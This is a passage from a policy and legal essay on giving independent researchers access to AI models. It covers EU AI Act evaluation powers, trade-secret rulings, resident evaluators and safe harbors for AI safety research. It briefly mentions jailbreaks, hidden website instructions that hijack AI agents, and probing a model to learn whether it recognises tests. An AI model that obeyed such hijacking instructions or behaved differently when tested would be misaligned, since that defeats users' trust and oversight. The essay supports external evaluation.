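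Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and anything else it needs to check that a developer is obeying the Act. It must explain why and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks at European level, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

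Article 92's wording is broad enough to cover an interface that returns activations, though it does not mention weights or activations. The voluntary Code of Practice lists activations among the things outside evaluators may need, which would help the Commission argue that requesting this access is reasonable. Trade secrecy is not a ground for refusal, but Article 78 obliges everyone who applies the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

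The Commission can appoint outside experts, including interpretability researchers from universities, to carry out an evaluation. The developer would not choose them or edit their conclusions, but the Commission would set the questions, and Article 78 would bind the experts as well as the officials. They could examine a closed model's activations and still be unable to publish the details other scientists would need to check the result. Article 78 allows for the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, but these would not obviously cover an ordinary scientific paper.

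### A court that looks at the secret first

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how to resolve trade secret disputes between companies and people who request information from them. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer little information and said the rest was a trade secret.

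In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court held that the company could not withhold the information just by claiming it was secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that a country may not adopt a general rule denying such requests whenever trade secrets are involved.

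The company had to explain which personal data it used and how, and could do so by showing how different data would have changed the result. The customer still had no right to the algorithm. The Court said a complex formula would not be an adequate answer, because an ordinary person could not understand it. By the same reasoning, a bank that used a language model to reject loan applications could not satisfy the law by releasing the weights. The bank might also struggle to explain the principles the model had applied, since present interpretability tools often cannot identify them.

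The European court's ruling covers only people's requests about decisions based on their own data, so a researcher cannot use it to study a model in general. But its procedure would be useful elsewhere, because it requires a neutral party to review the information claimed as secret. Under SB 53, the developer decides what is secret, and outsiders see only the redacted version.

### The public, regulators and researchers

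These laws send information to different people, with different consequences for the secret and for science:

| Who receives it | Example | What happens to the secret | Who can check the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Training-data summaries under AB 2013 | It ends for everything published | Anyone |
| A regulator | Evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act | It survives if officials keep it confidential | Officials and their experts |
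| Approved researchers | Requests under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | It survives if they keep to the conditions of access | Readers of the published results, and others who obtain the same access |

American takings law favours disclosure to a regulator over publication, because a secret that officials keep is still worth something to its owner. Hattingh accepts that such disclosure might meet some of the public's needs, and that this helps xAI's argument against publication. But in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court also treated some uses of the company's data inside the agency as a possible taking, because they helped competitors register their own products. An American regulator that learned one developer's training methods would therefore have to avoid using them to benefit another, even if it kept them confidential.

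For interpretability research, access by approved researchers is the most useful of the three. The public can benefit from a study of a model's weights without having the weights, as long as the scientists who do the study can publish what they find. No American law entitles researchers to this kind of access to the internals of AI models.

### Evaluators inside developers

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress require outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

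Evaluators with a legal right to be on site would not need an invitation, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents that summer. If the law also let them choose their questions and run experiments on activations, it would remove two of the main limits on METR's investigation. But being on site does not guarantee either. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners in the largest banks. These examiners see far more than any outsider, and the law keeps most of what they learn confidential.

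According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Amodei runs one of those companies, and a large developer can absorb the cost of resident evaluators more easily than a small one. A revenue threshold would partly answer this objection, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Resident evaluators would also be an unlikely way to protect incumbents, since they would look for faults in the incumbents' own models.

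Developers might challenge such a law as a taking even if no secrets left their premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which xAI cites in its brief, the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by requiring them to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day. The Court added that government health and safety inspections are generally not takings. An evaluator sent by the government to test a model for dangerous abilities is much more like a safety inspector than a union organiser. A university scientist given access by law to study how the model does arithmetic is harder to classify. Congress might have to pay the developer for that access or make it a condition of public money, such as a research grant or government contract.

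## What would a safe harbor protect, and what would it leave closed?

A law that compels access takes years to pass, but a developer can lower researchers' legal risk at once by promising not to sue them. Software companies have long made such promises to people who report security flaws. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed extending these safe harbors to research on AI models.

### The model from computer security

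Someone who finds a security flaw in a company's website may have broken the law by looking for it. Many companies therefore publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out the systems people may test, how to report a flaw and when they may publish it. The company promises not to take legal action against those who follow the policy. GitHub, which hosts software projects, also promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. It declares that research under the policy counts as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

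That declaration can give a researcher more protection than a promise not to sue. Liability under both laws depends on whether the owner gave permission, so a researcher who has permission has a defence against prosecutors as well as against the company.

Clear authorisation may also help companies. According to *Safe Harbor*, a guide from HackerOne, a firm that runs disclosure programmes, it may help a company show that a researcher's test was not a data breach it must report under privacy law. HackerOne also advises companies to protect good-faith research by default, not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards.

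A safe harbor's scope depends largely on how the company defines good faith. IBM (2025) covers only research designed to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". If IBM counted damage to its reputation as harm, it could deny protection to a researcher whose findings embarrassed it.

### Two promises for AI research

Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises, because a researcher whom nobody sues can still lose an account.

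Under the legal promise, the developer would not bring or threaten legal action against people who do good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up claims for circumvention, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise would cover tests for anything the usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or misinformation, as well as tests for security flaws.

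Under the technical promise, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research for going against the company's interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users, and if they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

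Longpre and colleagues did not want developers to choose who qualifies. They write that researchers have a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its access programmes, and they note that other applicants may never get a reply. They suggest two forms of independent review, which a developer could combine.

In the first, an organisation would approve researchers in advance. It could be a university, a non-profit or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives academics computing power and AI tools. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them.

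The second relies on registration and appeals:

1. Before starting, the researchers register their names, institution, API key, timetable and any forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the developer's systems flag the account, staff look up the registration. They check that the institution is a recognised one, that the flagged prompts fit the plan, and that the researchers have kept to the disclosure rules.
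3. If the developer suspends the account anyway, the researchers can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This procedure favours people at established institutions. The paper's main example of a researcher who needed protection is Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, but he would probably have failed the check on institutions.

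### From the open letter to a standard text

In March 2024, when the proposal came out, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for independent evaluation. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for AI safety researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same proposal, called a safe harbor a top priority for policymakers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) addressed the related problem of how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

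California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had meanwhile asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most capable models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators. They argued that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and that these outsiders are more varied and have no commercial tie to the developer.

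They added that legal protection would not be enough without better ways to pass on what researchers find. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a report sent to a single developer may leave its competitors exposed. The same flaw may also affect products that other companies have built on the model.

The legislature did not adopt the recommendation on safe harbors in SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. The law protects certain developer employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer because developers that sign it agree not to take legal or technical action against the evaluators they admit after a model's release.

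In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues supported safe harbors for people who test under published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. They worried that a company might sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price, and that auditors might therefore avoid the riskiest models. Like Longpre and colleagues, they would protect testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

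Brundage and colleagues' main reservation is that a safe harbor could create a "liability gap". Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a model that then helps someone commit a large fraud. If one law shielded the auditor and another shielded any developer that had passed an audit, the victims might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore reject blanket immunity and would require researchers to show, if a dispute arose, that they had met the safe harbor's conditions. This danger mostly concerns auditors whose approval other people rely on, because a university laboratory that publishes a paper on a model's faults has not vouched for the model's safety.

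The same month, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the firm's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting security researchers does not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance, but Cohen thought the industry should act without waiting for it.

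A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from its terms of service "on a limited basis". It also promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. The exemption covers tests for flaws, vulnerabilities and "unintended" outcomes, which would include many studies of bias or deception.

### What leading developers have adopted

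The leading developers have not generally made promises this broad. Anthropic runs its security programme on HackerOne's platform but has written its own terms. In the May 2026 version, it promises that "we will not pursue any legal action because of your research", but only to people who "in our sole determination" have made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to drop this condition.

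Anthropic's programme covers faults in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and other problems with what Claude writes, so someone who jailbreaks Claude cannot count on the programme's safe harbor. Anthropic does invite people to report safety problems by email.

OpenAI extended its legal promise in 2024 to some research on model safety. In June 2026, its main disclosure page contained no such promise and referred researchers to the separate rules of its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. In March, OpenAI (2026) had announced a second bounty for safety problems, such as hidden instructions on a website that hijack a user's AI agent. Ordinary jailbreaks do not qualify, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological weapons, and chooses who may join.

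OpenAI also has a network of outside testers, whom it selects by application. CyberScoop reports that some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year. Members have permission to test, but the network does not protect people who were turned down or never applied.

The three most detailed texts differ as follows:

| | Draft by Longpre and colleagues | Standard text from HackerOne | Security policy of Anthropic |
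|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules | Anyone who tests in good faith | Anyone who follows the rules, except people under US sanctions |
| Research covered | Any model behaviour, including what the usage policy forbids | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes | Security flaws in infrastructure and code |
| Contract claims | Waived for the research | Waived on a limited basis | No separate waiver, but a general promise not to sue |
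| Computer-crime and circumvention claims | Research counts as authorised; no circumvention claims | Research counts as authorised; no action for bypassing technical protections | General promise only |
| Trade secret claims | Not named; general promise only | Not named; general promise only | Not named; general promise only |
| Account suspensions | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, and a right of appeal | No promise | No promise |
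| Main duties | Report flaws, usually wait 90 days, delete other people's data | Report the research, avoid harm, take no sensitive data, build no competing product | Report flaws, keep no data, wait for written confirmation before publishing |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | The text does not settle this | Anthropic alone |

In all three texts, protection against trade secret claims is the least certain part. A promise not to take legal action should cover misappropriation claims, but the duties placed on researchers can remove that protection. HackerOne lists removing sensitive data as conduct that may not be in good faith, and a developer could say that its architecture is sensitive. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the tension and note that disclosure policies often forbid people to publicise a company's valuable secrets. A researcher could therefore be protected while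 testing a model but still risk a claim for publishing the result. A better text would mention trade secrets explicitly and state which facts about a model researchers may publish.

### Could criminals claim good faith?

A fraudster trying to get scam messages out of a model could call it research. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Anyone who used the messages on real victims would break the rules and lose the protection. This reply is convincing for the legal promise, since a promise not to sue gives little to criminals who already ignore the contract.

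The technical promise is riskier, because a criminal can do damage while an account stays open. Staff also could not investigate the motives behind every banned account, since Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million of them between January and June, or about 63,000 a day. With registration, staff would need to examine only the flagged accounts that match a registered project, and an impostor would have to deceive a university as well as the developer.

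Universities would bear some of the burden. A university held responsible for everything its researchers did with its keys might turn down the most sensitive projects, which are often the ones that most need protection.

Developers also fear that competitors would pose as scientists to copy their models. To address this, HackerOne states that reverse engineering, training or duplication for a competing product may fall outside good faith. Detection will still produce mistakes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about suspected copying. If one company shared a false alarm about a research group, the group could lose access to several models at once. An independent appeal would then be more important than when each company acted alone.

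### What a company cannot promise

A developer cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, but it can weaken the case by declaring the research authorised, because prosecutors would then struggle to show that the researcher had accessed the developer's computers without permission. Permission is no defence, however, if the model's output is itself illegal, as some images are. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, to create their own safe harbors. Belgium has protected security researchers by law since 2023, provided that they report flaws promptly and do only what is needed to prove them.

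A developer also cannot waive other people's rights. If a test of ChatGPT brings out long passages from a novel or a stranger's medical details, OpenAI's promise does not bind the novelist or the patient. A cloud company that hosts a model for its developer may also have its own terms. Under HackerOne's text, third parties are not bound, and a company that adopts it offers only to confirm that the research was in good faith. A judge might give that confirmation some weight, but it would not cover the researcher's legal fees.

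### Can a company take the promise back?

Companies can withdraw voluntary promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that some companies were abandoning earlier commitments. Anthropic reserves the right to change its security policy at any time, although the old terms continue to apply to flaws disclosed before the change. A researcher who is halfway through a year-long study and has nothing to disclose yet has no such guarantee.

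HackerOne makes withdrawal slightly harder, because only its staff can switch off the AI text once a company has adopted it. But the text covers research that people report "while this program is active", so a researcher who was still writing up the results when the programme ended might lose protection.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on, which would help a researcher who could show that they did the work under the earlier terms. A statute would give more secure protection than a promise. The EU's Code of Practice falls between the two in security, because a developer that left it would still have to satisfy the AI Act.

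### A researcher who uses the API

Suppose a researcher wants to infer the width of a closed model's layers from its API, in breach of a ban on reverse engineering. If the developer had adopted the draft safe harbor by Longpre and colleagues, the researcher would have a good claim to protection from a lawsuit and from suspension, but would have to present the work as the study of a flaw. That description is plausible because the API would be leaking design information that the developer wants to keep secret, and Carlini and colleagues treated their own measurements this way.

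OpenAI might even pay for such a report, since its new bounty covers "vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information". Publishing is harder, and even Carlini and colleagues, who had OpenAI's approval, could not publish every width they found. Anthropic's policy does not let researchers keep the data they collect, so other scientists could not check the results. Researchers must also wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about the flaw, and the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to give it.

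Research that does not look for a flaw is also less protected. HackerOne's text covers testing for problems and requires that people use the results mainly to make AI systems safer. A study of how a model does arithmetic would qualify only if the researchers could connect it to an error or a risk.

### A researcher who needs activations

A second researcher wants to train a probe on Claude's activations to find out whether the model recognises tests. No promise in the table would help, because Anthropic's API does not return activations and a waiver does not oblige the company to provide them. If the researcher found a security hole that exposed the activations, the policy would protect a report of the hole but would not allow the researcher to download and study the activations.

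Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compares seven developers and shows that deeper access was rare. Its entry for Anthropic named one outsider with employee-level access, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI offered a service for training its models further. Google DeepMind and xAI had released the weights of less capable models, while Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had released the weights of their leading models. The second researcher needs no safe harbor to study released weights, but Claude's weights have not been released.

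Longpre and colleagues write that rigorous research often requires access to a model's internal representations. They describe protection from suspension as a precondition for wider and deeper access, not a substitute for it.

Their draft would become useful to the second researcher if Anthropic agreed to provide the activations. The access agreement could include the promise not to restrict research for conflicting with the company's interests, a fixed date after which the researcher may publish, and a right to appeal to someone outside the company. METR's investigators had no such terms at OpenAI.
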